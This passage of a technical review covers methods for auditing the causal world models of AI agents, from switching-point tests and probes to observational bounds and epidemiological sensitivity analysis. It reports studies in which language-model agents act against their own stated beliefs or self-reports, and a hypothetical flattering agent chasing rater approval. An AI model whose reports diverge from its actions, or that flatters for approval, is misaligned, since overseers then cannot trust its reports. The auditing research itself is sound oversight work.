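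The auditor uses these ranges to decide which arrows to draw. Richens and Everitt include an arrow from X to Y only if the range for Y under do(X = 1) does not overlap the range under do(X = 0). If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.3, the ranges are 0.72–0.88 and 0.23–0.37, so the auditor draws the arrow. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.75, the second range is 0.675–0.825, which overlaps the first, so the arrow is left out. As long as the regret bound holds, the recovered graph has no false arrows, but it can miss weak causes. This is a serious limitation when the stakes are high, because a cause that raises the risk of disaster by one in a thousand counts as weak.

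Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden binary variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever both options satisfied the regret bound. With the bound at 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options, the method found the right direction of causation in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation satisfied the other premises by construction, so it shows how regret affects the method's accuracy, but not how well the method would work on a trained agent.

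### Agents whose actions change the environment

A self-driving car that changes lanes affects the traffic it then faces, which violates the last premise in the table. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an algorithm that drops this premise. In its example, a decision D affects X, X may affect Y, and the payoff is 1 if D matches Y. (The paper defines the payoff as "D AND Y", but its calculation uses a match.) The auditor applies do(X = 0) with probability q and do(Y = 1) otherwise. The agent switches its decision at q = 5/7, which implies that P(Y = 0 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7. The same procedure with do(X = 1) gives 0.1, so X causes Y.

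The algorithm works because setting X cuts the link from D to X. During the test the decision cannot influence Y, so the calculation is the same as for an agent that does not affect its environment. Because the link is cut, the algorithm also does not recover how the decision affects the variables it directly influences, and it takes as given which variables those are. It would miss the greenhouse agent's mistaken belief about the price of electricity, because the price responds directly to the agent's decision.

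The algorithm also requires an optimal agent. It can handle several agents if one of them is optimal under every intervention and the others follow fixed policies. The auditor treats the others as part of the environment, recovers the model from the optimal agent, and can then calculate the best policies for the rest. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove the general result that such agents must have learned a causal model even when their actions affect the environment. They also apply this result to tasks in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of the state.

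### Agents with many goals

Changing an agent's environment is often harder than giving it a new goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an auditor can recover a transition model by varying only the goals. The paper assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities do not change over time.

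For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens with probability P. The auditor asks it to push the door ten times and achieve either "at most r openings" or "more than r openings". The robot's first action commits it to one of these goals. When r is 0, "more than r" is the better choice unless the door hardly ever opens. As r rises, the robot eventually switches to "at most r". If it switches at r = 3, P is between about 0.26 and 0.35. A goal with more pushes would narrow the range. Here r has the same role as α in the switching method.

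The theorem covers agents that achieve every goal of up to n successive sub-goals at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the recovered one, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a goal depth of n = 50 and a failure rate of δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for a transition of probability 0.5 and at most 0.02 for one of probability 0.01. With the latter bound, the auditor cannot distinguish a hazard that occurs once in a hundred attempts from one that never occurs or one that occurs three times in a hundred. Guaranteeing an error of no more than 0.005 for such a hazard would take goals with nearly 900 sub-goals, and an error of no more than 0.001 would take about 22,000. Richens and colleagues likewise conclude that an imperfect agent, or one that pursues only goals of limited length, need not have learned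 about improbable transitions at all.

Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely. The switching method can still measure the beliefs of an agent that makes a single decision, because the auditor supplies known odds by intervening. If the auditor can change only the agent's goals, and those goals extend just one step ahead, the auditor has no known odds to compare with the agent's beliefs.

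To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on records of random behaviour there. Agents trained on more data could pursue longer goals. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. But the errors are averages over all transitions, so a single dangerous transition could have a large error even when the average is low.

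The recovered transition model also contains less information than a causal graph, as the example of the robot with the red and blue blocks showed. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves related results, called selection theorems, about what an agent must have learned to perform well on a given family of tasks. The theorems require low regret only on average and allow the agent to choose at random. The tasks are again either-or bets on how often a transition will occur. If one bet succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one a tenth of the time succeeds 7.5% less often than it could. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can be wrong about clear-cut bets, and its choice probabilities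 across many bets yield an estimate of the transition probability. Nearly even bets provide little information, since choosing wrongly barely lowers the agent's success rate.

Requiring the premise to hold only on average makes it much easier to check, but lets an auditor conclude less. For example, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. Losing every bet about one of these combinations would add at most 0.0005 to an agent's average regret.

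Nayebi also shows that if choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the recovered probabilities answer questions about do(action), the second level of Pearl's hierarchy, but do not in general answer counterfactual questions, the third level. When the agent sees only part of the state, low regret no longer determines the environment's transition probabilities. It still implies that the agent's memory distinguishes between histories that call for clearly different predictions, provided that the tasks test the difference.

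### The true model or the agent's own

These theorems assume an agent is competent in order to infer facts about the world from its choices, but an auditor is looking for places where the agent is not competent. Suppose the true value of p is 0.8 but the agent believes it is 0.6. The agent switches at α = 0.833. Just below that point it takes the sure 0.5 when the bet is worth almost 0.667, so its regret is close to 0.167. An auditor who assumed a regret of at most 0.05 would wrongly conclude from the switch that p lies between 0.54 and 0.66. If the auditor instead took the switch as evidence of the agent's belief, they would correctly record 0.6, and could then discover the agent's error by repeatedly setting X to 1 and counting how often Y = 1.

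Richens and colleagues show how to justify this second reading. They replace the true environment in their premise with the agent's own model, M:

P_M(goal achieved | π) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P_M(goal achieved), where the maximum is over all policies.

The agent only has to choose policies that are nearly the best according to M, even if they do poorly in reality. The theorem and its error bound still hold, but the algorithm returns M instead of the true transition probabilities.

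The flattering agent expects approval for 60% of flattering answers and 40% of honest ones, when honest answers would actually get 80%. Suppose the auditor announces that only a share α of flattering answers will reach the rater and that the rest will count as rejected. The agent now expects approval for only 0.6α of its flattering answers, so it should switch to honesty when α falls below 0.667. An agent with correct beliefs would have been honest from the start, so the switch reveals that this agent had a false belief about an action it had never taken, provided that it really wants approval.

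The new premise also assumes that a single model lies behind all the agent's choices, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Their original theorem derives the existence of a world model from performance, which an auditor can measure, while the subjective version assumes the model exists. Nobody can measure how well an agent performs, judged by its own beliefs, without already knowing its model.

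An auditor can at least test whether the choices are consistent. If the agent believes that p = 0.6 and the sure payment drops from 0.5 to 0.4, it should switch at 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.667. If it switches at 0.8 instead, that implies a belief of 0.5, and no single value of p explains its switches at both payments. This check follows from the switching formula, but the published experiments do not include it. A failure would show that the auditor is wrong about the agent's utility, its trust in the announcements, or whether it has a stable model at all. Passing would be weaker evidence, since the agent that values the prize at 0.75 would also pass.

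Economists have long inferred beliefs from choices. Leonard Savage's theorem assigns a utility function and a set of beliefs to any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues object that it may also be possible to assign beliefs to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing. Their own version needs only the agent's chosen actions, rather than the ranking of all the options that Savage's needs, and it tolerates inconsistency up to δ. The auditor must still observe choices under many different goals. An auditor who sees only ordinary behaviour in training can recover much less, as "What observed behaviour leaves undetermined" explains.

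### Probes and self-reports

Two other methods don't require so many choices. An auditor with access to a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can train a small classifier called a probe to predict some fact about the world from them. If the agent is a language model, the auditor can also ask it questions about cause and effect.

Probing can detect knowledge that an agent's choices would not reveal because the agent fails to use it, for instance when it plans badly. But Richens and colleagues point out that a probe usually has to be trained separately for each agent, on facts the auditor has chosen in advance, and that it can be unclear whether the knowledge lies in the agent or in the probe. Most probes also recover the present state of the world, whereas an auditor of causal assumptions needs to know what the agent expects an action to cause.

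Researchers found that a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions outside the training distribution. This is the strongest kind of support for a probe because it shows that the network uses the information, which successful decoding alone does not show.

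Language model agents can behave quite differently, as Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They studied gpt-oss-20b, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts, in a small text maze. The agent had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and could see the whole maze at every step. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's location and the state of the key and door, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. Their "belief-action gap" is the value the agent loses, by these inferred values, when it takes its actual action instead of the best action given the belief decoded by the probes.

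| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy: whether the agent has the key | 100.0% | 89.5% |
| Probe accuracy: exact location | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Probe accuracy: location to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |
| Average belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions matched its decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs became less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that the better actions did not come only from a more precise picture of the maze. But this result depends on the accuracy of both the probes and the inferred values. The probes read different tokens before and after reasoning, so the agent may have known its location just as well but represented it in a form that was harder to decode. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among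 four directions. Some of the measured gap between actions and beliefs may therefore come from error in the inferred values.

The self-reports provide more direct evidence. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and moved into the wall anyway. They also tracked the agent's preferred action and questioned it about the maze while it reasoned. Of the 682 changes in preferred action, only 14 coincided with any of six reports about the current state switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good action to a worse one, all six reports remained correct. An auditor who relied on the reports would have found no error to explain those 66 choices. The reports came from separate runs of the model, so they may not reflect the computation that produced the action.

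Okcu and colleagues then intervened to find out what controlled the choice. They gave the agent one maze position together with part of its reasoning from a different position. The agent put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the action that belonged with the transplanted reasoning, and at most 0.17 on the action it had originally taken from the current position. Editing the activations had much less effect. They added a direction associated with a particular action at a site where a probe could tell how settled the agent's decision was. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations across the last 12 tokens of reasoning did so in 20.8%. Other edits might have worked better, but the result shows why an auditor should not assume that an agent acts on information just because a probe can read it.

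Disagreement between the methods is useful to an auditor. If an agent's reports and activations are right about a hazard but it acts as if the hazard were absent, correcting its beliefs will not help. Its choices still determine the regret, so the model inferred from them is the better guide to what it will do in similar situations. However, the maze experiment tested only beliefs about the current state. An auditor could test whether an agent's reports about the effects of interventions match its choices by asking it for the relevant probabilities and comparing its answers with those its switching points imply.

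### How many choices an audit needs

The recovery theorems assume that the auditor can learn the agent's exact policy under every intervention. In practice, each experiment yields one action. Richens and Everitt's algorithm estimates a switching point by drawing α at random many times and counting how often the agent chooses each option. In the betting example, about 3,800 choices would give an estimate of p with a standard error of 0.01. If the agent always gives the same answer to the same question and switches only once, the auditor can instead repeatedly halve the interval containing the switching point, which gives similar precision after seven choices. For the environment with ten binary variables, counting could take about 20 million choices in total, and halving about 36,000.

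Halving is unreliable when the agent's choices are partly random, because one unlucky answer sends the search into the wrong half. Repeating the experiment cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from regret. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, a switch at 0.625 shows only that p is between 0.72 and 0.88. Errors also accumulate, because the procedure uses its estimates for variables near the utility to calculate estimates for variables further upstream.

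Nobody has proved how these errors combine. Levine lists as an open problem how many sampled actions are enough to recover the causal graph, and every conditional probability to within a chosen error η, when the variables are binary, the utility is known and regret is at most δ. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where one can compute exactly which models fit the agent's behaviour, and measuring how much worse the algorithm does when it has to estimate the switching points from samples.

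## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Many auditors cannot announce interventions or set an agent new goals. They only have records of what the agent could observe in its training environment, what it chose and what happened next. Bellot and colleagues work out what an auditor can infer from these records about the agent's choices once conditions change. Their results are bounds, which are ranges that contain every value compatible with the records and a few assumptions about the agent.

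### When an auditor can rule out a decision

As before, the agent picks the decision its causal model M̂ ranks highest, and it is grounded, meaning that for every decision, M̂ gives the correct distribution of all the variables in the training environment. The auditor knows the agent's utility Y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The records must include every decision in every kind of situation. An agent that has settled on one treatment produces no data about the other, so the auditor may need records from when the agent was still exploring.

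The preference gap is the difference between the utilities the agent expects from two decisions, d and d′, after a shift σ and in a context c (what the agent observes before it decides):

Δ = E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d), c] − E_M̂[Y | do(σ, d′), c].

If Δ is positive, the agent prefers d. The auditor does not know M̂, but can calculate the smallest Δ among all models that fit the records. If that value is above zero, the agent will not choose d′. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the auditor can rule out at least one decision in this way, and strongly predictable if the auditor can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

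Their first theorem covers shifts that fix some variables Z at values z. The auditor can rule out d′ if and only if there is another decision d with L(d) > H(d′), where

L(d) = k_d · E_d[Y | c, z] / (k_d + m_d),

H(d′) = (k_d′ · E_d′[Y | c, z] + m_d′) / (k_d′ + m_d′).

P_d and E_d are probabilities and averages in the training environment when the agent takes decision d. The share of cases that were in context c and already had Z = z is k_d = P_d(c, z), and their recorded utility is k_d · E_d[Y | c, z]. The share of cases in which Z had some other value is m_d = 1 − P_d(z), and no record shows how these would have turned out with Z set to z. L is the lowest utility the agent could expect from d, which the auditor calculates by assuming that all these unrecorded outcomes would be in context c with a utility of 0. H is the highest utility it could expect from d′, which the auditor calculates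 by assuming that all the corresponding outcomes for d′ would be in context c with a utility of 1. Each denominator is the share of cases that would be in context c under the assumption used for that bound.

In the medical example, a second drug fixes blood pressure, Z, at 1. If the agent has no other information about the patient, both denominators equal 1 and the calculation is short.

| | Successes on record with Z = 1 | Cases with Z = 0 | Expected success under do(Z = 1) |
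|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 1.0 |

The gap in favour of treatment 1 could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 could be as low as 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. In the alternative model in "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous", the gap in favour of treatment 1 is exactly the worst case of −0.4.

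The ranges in the last column also follow from a general result in causal inference. Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation* that P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) lies between P(x, Y = 1) and 1 − P(x, Y = 0), and that observational data alone cannot narrow this range. Bellot and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an agent's beliefs. A grounded agent and an auditor with the same data face the same ambiguity, and the auditor cannot see how the agent has resolved it.

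The theorem also implies how much the training data must cover. Suppose there is no context, the decision does not affect Z, and the two decisions succeed at rates s and s′ among cases with Z = z. The smallest possible gap is then P(z) · (1 + s − s′) − 1. In the example, s = 1 and s′ = 0.5, so the auditor could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the training patients had Z = 1, but the actual share was 40%. Even if one decision always worked and the other never did, ruling out the second would require Z = z in more than half of the training cases. If Z = z never occurred in training, the smallest possible gap is −1, so records of this kind are no help in such cases.

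The requirement can be stricter within a particular context. If that context accounts for a tenth of training cases, the auditor can rule out a decision there only if Z = z in more than 90% of all cases, because the intervention might move many other cases into that context, with unknown results.

The agent's choices do not appear in these formulas. Once the auditor assumes that the agent is grounded, the bounds depend only on how the environment responds to each decision, so an auditor who had tested the treatments without observing the agent would calculate the same bounds. Observing the agent still helps to check the assumptions. A grounded agent that maximises expected utility gives treatment 1 in the training environment, so if this agent gives treatment 0, at least one assumption is false.

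### What narrows or widens the bounds

Bellot and colleagues also consider cases where the auditor knows more about the agent, and cases where the agent only roughly meets the assumptions. The table shows the smallest possible preference gap in the medical example for several of these cases. A positive number means the auditor can rule out the other treatment.

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
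|---|---|---|
| The agent has also learned from a trial of the second drug | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| No confounding remains within two measured groups of patients | 0.44 | −0.56 |
| The assumptions of the first theorem | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's probabilities may be off by 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| The agent pursues a proxy that is satisfied in at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| The shift is unspecified, but 90% of patients then have Z = 1 | −0.56 | −0.89 |
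| The shift is unspecified | −1 | −1 |

**Further environments.** A trial of the second drug would settle the matter only if the agent learned from it. If only the auditor saw the results, the auditor would learn how the environment works but not what the agent believes. Partial experiments can also help. Suppose the shift fixes both blood pressure and diet, and that in training each independently has the required value in 70% of cases. Both then have it in 49% of cases, and the smallest gap, using the success rates above, is 0.49 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.27. If the agent has also trained where blood pressure alone was fixed, with the same success rates, the relevant share is 70% and the smallest gap is 0.05, so the auditor can rule out treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that adding environments never loosens the bounds.

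**No remaining confounding.** The second row rests on an invented case. Suppose a measured factor divides the patients with Z = 1 into two equal groups, that treatment 0 works for 40% of one and 60% of the other, and that treatment 1 works for everyone in both. If nothing else confounds blood pressure and outcome within the groups, each treatment's success rate under the second drug is a weighted average of its rates in the two groups. This gives 0.44 to 0.56 for treatment 0 and exactly 1 for treatment 1. What matters for prediction is whether the agent makes this assumption, not whether it is true. An agent that wrongly ignores confounding is easier to predict than one that allows for it. (The bounds for auditors who can limit the strength of confounding are in "Sensitivity analysis for agents trained on recorded data".)

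Under approximate grounding, the agent's probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones. Bellot and colleagues measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, they report gaps of −0.55 and −0.88. They found these by trying random distributions within the limit, which can miss the worst case. Direct calculation gives −0.6 and −0.9, because each of the probabilities involved can fall by 0.1 unless it is already zero.

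The agent may have learned to pursue a proxy goal that only resembles Y. Bellot and colleagues assume that when a treatment succeeds, the agent counts it as a success at least 90% of the time. This assumption can never rule out a decision, even if the figure is 100%, because the agent might also count every failure as a success. To rule anything out, the auditor would also need a limit on how often the agent counts failures as successes.

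Suppose the shift is unspecified, so the agent learns only that blood pressure works differently at a new hospital. It might conclude that every patient's blood pressure is now the reverse of what it would have been. It might also believe that treatment 0 worked only at patients' old blood pressure, and that treatment 1 will work for everyone at the new one. The gap in favour of treatment 1 is then 1, and an agent with the opposite beliefs about the treatments has a gap of −1. Bellot and colleagues prove that no training records can narrow this range.

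Data on patients at the new hospital help a little. If the agent and the auditor both know that 90% of them have Z = 1, the gap in favour of treatment 1 among those patients is at least −0.56. The published formula gives a lower bound of −1 in the other direction, but it allows a success rate above 1, and correcting this raises the bound to −0.89.

### Perceived fairness and harm

An auditor may also want to know whether the agent itself takes its decisions to be unfair or harmful. Bellot and colleagues define both in terms of M̂, using counterfactuals. For fairness they compare two groups, z₀ and z₁, defined by a protected attribute such as sex. The fairness gap for members of group z₀ is the utility the agent would expect if these same people had belonged to group z₁, minus the utility it expects for them as they are:

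Υ = E_M̂[Y_{d, z₁} | z₀, c] − E_M̂[Y_d | z₀, c].

The agent perceives its decision as fair if Υ = 0. The records determine the second term but contain nothing about the first, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent grants loans, utility is 1 when the borrower repays, and 70% of borrowers in group z₀ repay. Then Υ lies between −0.7 and 0.3. The interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, however many records there are. An auditor therefore cannot show that the agent perceives its decisions as unfair, or as nearly fair.

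This limit applies to an auditor who can only observe the agent's behaviour. A formula in the proof implies that, with two groups, the agent's beliefs about the effect of setting the attribute would determine Υ. For example, if the groups are equally large, 80% of group z₁ repay, and the agent would expect 78% of all borrowers to repay if everyone belonged to z₁, then it must expect (0.78 − 0.5 × 0.8) / 0.5 = 76% of group z₀ to repay in that case, so Υ = 0.06. Nobody can run this experiment on sex or race. An experimenter can change the sex or race stated on an application form, but that is a different variable from the applicant's actual sex or race.

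Bellot and colleagues contrast this result with direct discrimination, which compares the two groups while an intervention holds every other variable fixed. They say an auditor can bound direct discrimination, but their bounds have width 2 − P(c), where P(c) is the share of cases in context c. The interval is therefore never narrower than 1, and it too always includes zero, so it is no more conclusive.

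Harm is more tractable. The perceived harm of a decision d, compared with a baseline d₀, is the share of people who in the agent's model would do well under d₀ and badly under d. No record shows one person under both decisions, but the success rates limit how large this share can be. The theorem as printed bounds the share who would do well under both decisions, because it has E_d[Y] where 1 − E_d[Y] belongs. Tian and Pearl's result gives the correct version:

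max(0, E_d₀[Y] − E_d[Y]) ≤ harm ≤ min(E_d₀[Y], 1 − E_d[Y]).

In the training environment, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%. The perceived harm of giving treatment 0 instead of treatment 1 is therefore between 0.2 and 0.6, so an agent that gives treatment 0 believes that at least a fifth of its patients are worse off as a result. The perceived harm of giving treatment 1 instead of treatment 0 is between 0 and 0.4. The lower bound is above zero only when a decision is worse than the baseline on average. If an agent chooses the option with the best average result, these records can therefore never show that it knowingly harms anyone, and can only give an upper bound on the harm it might perceive.

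Under the second drug, the range of possible harm from treatment 0 widens to between 0.2 and 0.8. Among the 40% of patients who already had Z = 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works for half, which accounts for a harm of 0.2. The other 60% could add between 0 and 0.6.

### Whether language-model agents meet the premises

Observed behaviour does not settle whether a single coherent causal model describes an agent. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) proves that if an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, the agent can be described as maximising expected utility in a causal model. It also establishes when that model is unique. An auditor who only watches the agent cannot check the axioms, because that requires knowing the agent's preferences between interventions.

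There is more evidence on the simpler question of whether a language model's answers and decisions about an uncertain fact reflect one underlying belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. They inferred a single number for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were less predictable, and often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet.

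The belief also depended on the reasoning before it. Smolin and Wilder sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case from each of two models, then asked for a probability several times after each line. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning.

The bounds cover every model that fits the training records, so they still hold for an agent that reasons its way to one grounded model today and another tomorrow. But this instability means the auditor can no longer treat one copy's choice under the second drug as a guide to what the next copy will do.

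*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families maximise expected utility. Each model gave a probability from the evidence alone, then saw the same evidence with costs attached. In one case, supporting a student unnecessarily costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the right choice is to offer support whenever the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The models often acted against the probability they had just stated. They also changed that probability when costs were added, although the evidence was the same. Further training reduced both failures, including in subject areas it had not covered.

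The two failures affect the bounds differently. When an agent sometimes picks a slightly worse option, Bellot and colleagues let the auditor rule out d′ only if the smallest gap exceeds λ, the largest difference in utility that the agent might overlook. Beliefs that change with the stakes are at best approximately grounded. If they stray by at most ε in total variation distance, and there is no context, a smallest gap above 2ε + λ is enough to rule out a decision. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, reaching that gap would require more than five sixths of the training patients to have Z = 1, instead of more than two thirds.

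Measuring λ is difficult. In the maze experiment with gpt-oss-20b, Okcu and colleagues found that the agent's choices lost value even when the probes decoded every part of the state correctly, by an average of 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after. These losses are measured in values inferred from the agent's moves, so an auditor cannot convert them into λ. The agent also changed its preferred action six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through its reasoning, so its choice may depend on how long it is allowed to think.

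Some agents do not maximise expected utility even roughly. Bellot and colleagues mention systems trained never to take actions that count as harmful, whatever the expected benefit. The theorem could wrongly rule out the option such an agent will choose, because the agent has refused a better one. An auditor who knows which actions are forbidden can avoid this error by removing them before comparing the others.

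*Grounding* is the hardest premise to defend for language models. Bellot and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the environment concerned, because its training included the results of its own decisions. A general-purpose language model that a hospital installs as an adviser has learned mostly from text, and its training may not have included any results of its advice there. Richens and colleagues note that confounding, limited data and unpredictability also limit how accurately any agent can learn to model an open environment.

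Good forecasts do not establish grounding either. *CivWorldBench* (2026) tests language models as world models in a strategy game, where they also advise a player. In one case, a model pointed out that the player had mistaken a conditional risk of losing cities for a certainty. Its advice to spend the remaining gold on a single fortified defender saved two cities. Another model recommended a tax rise, which meant less research, to pay for defences against an attack that never came. The quality of the advice depended on judging the opponent's intentions and what the player would give up by taking precautions there. A test of forecasting by association does not measure either judgement.

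If the agent is not grounded and the auditor cannot limit its error, the bounds are invalid, not just wide. Suppose the agent believes that treatment 1 works for nobody with Z = 1. The success rate it expects from treatment 1 under the second drug could then be as low as zero, below the supposed minimum of 0.4. The auditor may not be able to detect this error from the agent's choices in training, because the agent could still give treatment 1 in training if it were pessimistic enough about treatment 0.

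An auditor could ask the agent for its predictions and compare them with the records. Bellot and colleagues leave such reports out of their framework because an agent may not act on what it says. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives two tests of whether it does, and neither requires knowing the agent's utility. If an agent acts on its stated probability, its action should provide no further information about the truth once that probability is known. As the stated probability rises, its choices should also shift towards actions that are better if the event occurs. In four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information about the diagnosis that their stated probabilities did not, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. These diagnoses were made under ordinary conditions, so an auditor who relied on an agent's predictions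 about the second drug would need to repeat the tests with patients who take it.

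## Sensitivity analysis in epidemiology

The bounds on an agent's preferences are often too wide to rule anything out, because they allow for hidden causes of any strength. Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they judge a treatment from records. They often use sensitivity analysis, which means calculating from the observed association how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn their conclusion. Finding out whether such a cause exists requires other evidence, such as a measurement of the suspected cause or a negative control (see "Tests that can show a causal model to be wrong").

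### The smoking dispute

In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not cause lung cancer, and that some genetic trait might both incline people to smoke and make them prone to the disease. One large study had found lung cancer 10.73 times as common among smokers. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that a difference this large was too great to come from an indirect association.

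Suppose Fisher was right, so that smoking has no effect and a gene accounts for the whole association. Let p₁ and p₀ be the shares of smokers and non-smokers who have the gene, and let r₁ and r₀ be the risks of cancer with and without it. The gene is more common among smokers and raises the risk. The observed risk ratio is then

RR = [p₁r₁ + (1 − p₁)r₀] / [p₀r₁ + (1 − p₀)r₀].

Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, gives a short proof of Cornfield's inequality. If you add the numerators of two fractions and add their denominators, the result lies between the two fractions. RR is formed this way from fractions equal to p₁/p₀ and (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀). The second is below 1, so RR can be at most p₁/p₀. For smoking, the gene would have to be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, so at most 9.3% of non-smokers could have it. James Schlesselman later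 proved that RR is also at most r₁/r₀, because RR is largest when every smoker has the gene and no non-smoker does. The gene would therefore also have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73.

### The bounding factor and the E-value

A gene that only just met both conditions would still be too weak. Write a for p₁/p₀ and b for r₁/r₀. If a and b are fixed, RR rises as the gene becomes more common, until every smoker has it and a share 1/a of non-smokers do. At that point RR equals

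B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, prove that B, the bounding factor, applies well beyond Fisher's case. The hidden cause can have many levels, stand for several causes at once, or change the effect of the exposure. For each level, compare how common it is among exposed people with how common it is among unexposed people; a is the largest of these ratios, and b is the largest ratio of risks between any two levels. The true risk ratio is then at least RR/B. With a and b both at 10.73, B is 5.63, so even a gene that strong would leave smokers with at least 10.73/5.63 = 1.91 times the risk. The inequality needs no assumption about the hidden cause, but an analyst must still assume values for a and b.

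VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a summary that spares the analyst this choice. The E-value is the smallest number that a and b, if equal, would have to reach to explain the whole association. Setting both to x gives x²/(2x − 1) = RR, and the solution is

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, E = 2 + √2 = 3.41. Substituting E for both ratios in the bounding factor gives 3.41²/(2 × 3.41 − 1) = 2. The hidden cause would be present in every exposed person and in 29% of unexposed people, and it would multiply the risk by 3.41. Unequal ratios, such as a = 3 and b = 4, can also give a bounding factor of 2.

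If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it before calculating the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1.

| Association | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value, estimate | E-value, interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02–14.36) | 20.95 | 15.52 |
| Formula feeding and infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.26 | 3.0 |
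| Breastfeeding and the mother's risk of ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The leukaemia result is less likely than the ovarian one to be due to chance (p < 0.001 versus p = 0.006), but a hidden cause could more easily explain it.

The same formula works for any threshold at which a decision would change. Suppose a treatment's side effects make it worthwhile only if it multiplies the chance of recovery by at least 1.5, and the ratio in the records is 2.5. The analyst applies the formula to 2.5/1.5 and gets 2.72, the strength of confounding that could reduce the ratio to 1.5. Explaining the effect away completely would take a strength of 4.44, so the decision to treat is more sensitive to confounding than the finding that the treatment works.

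The invented hospital from "Causal models, world models and what an audit compares" shows that a high E-value does not prove that a treatment works. Treated patients there were 2.3 times as likely to survive as untreated patients, which gives an E-value of about 4.1, yet the drug lowered survival. Natural resistance was 15 times as common among treated patients and determined which of them survived, so its associations with treatment and survival were both well above the E-value.

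### Rosenbaum's Γ and the robustness value

According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), methods based on Cornfield's work best for binary outcomes, with effects measured as risk ratios. Other methods describe the hidden cause differently.

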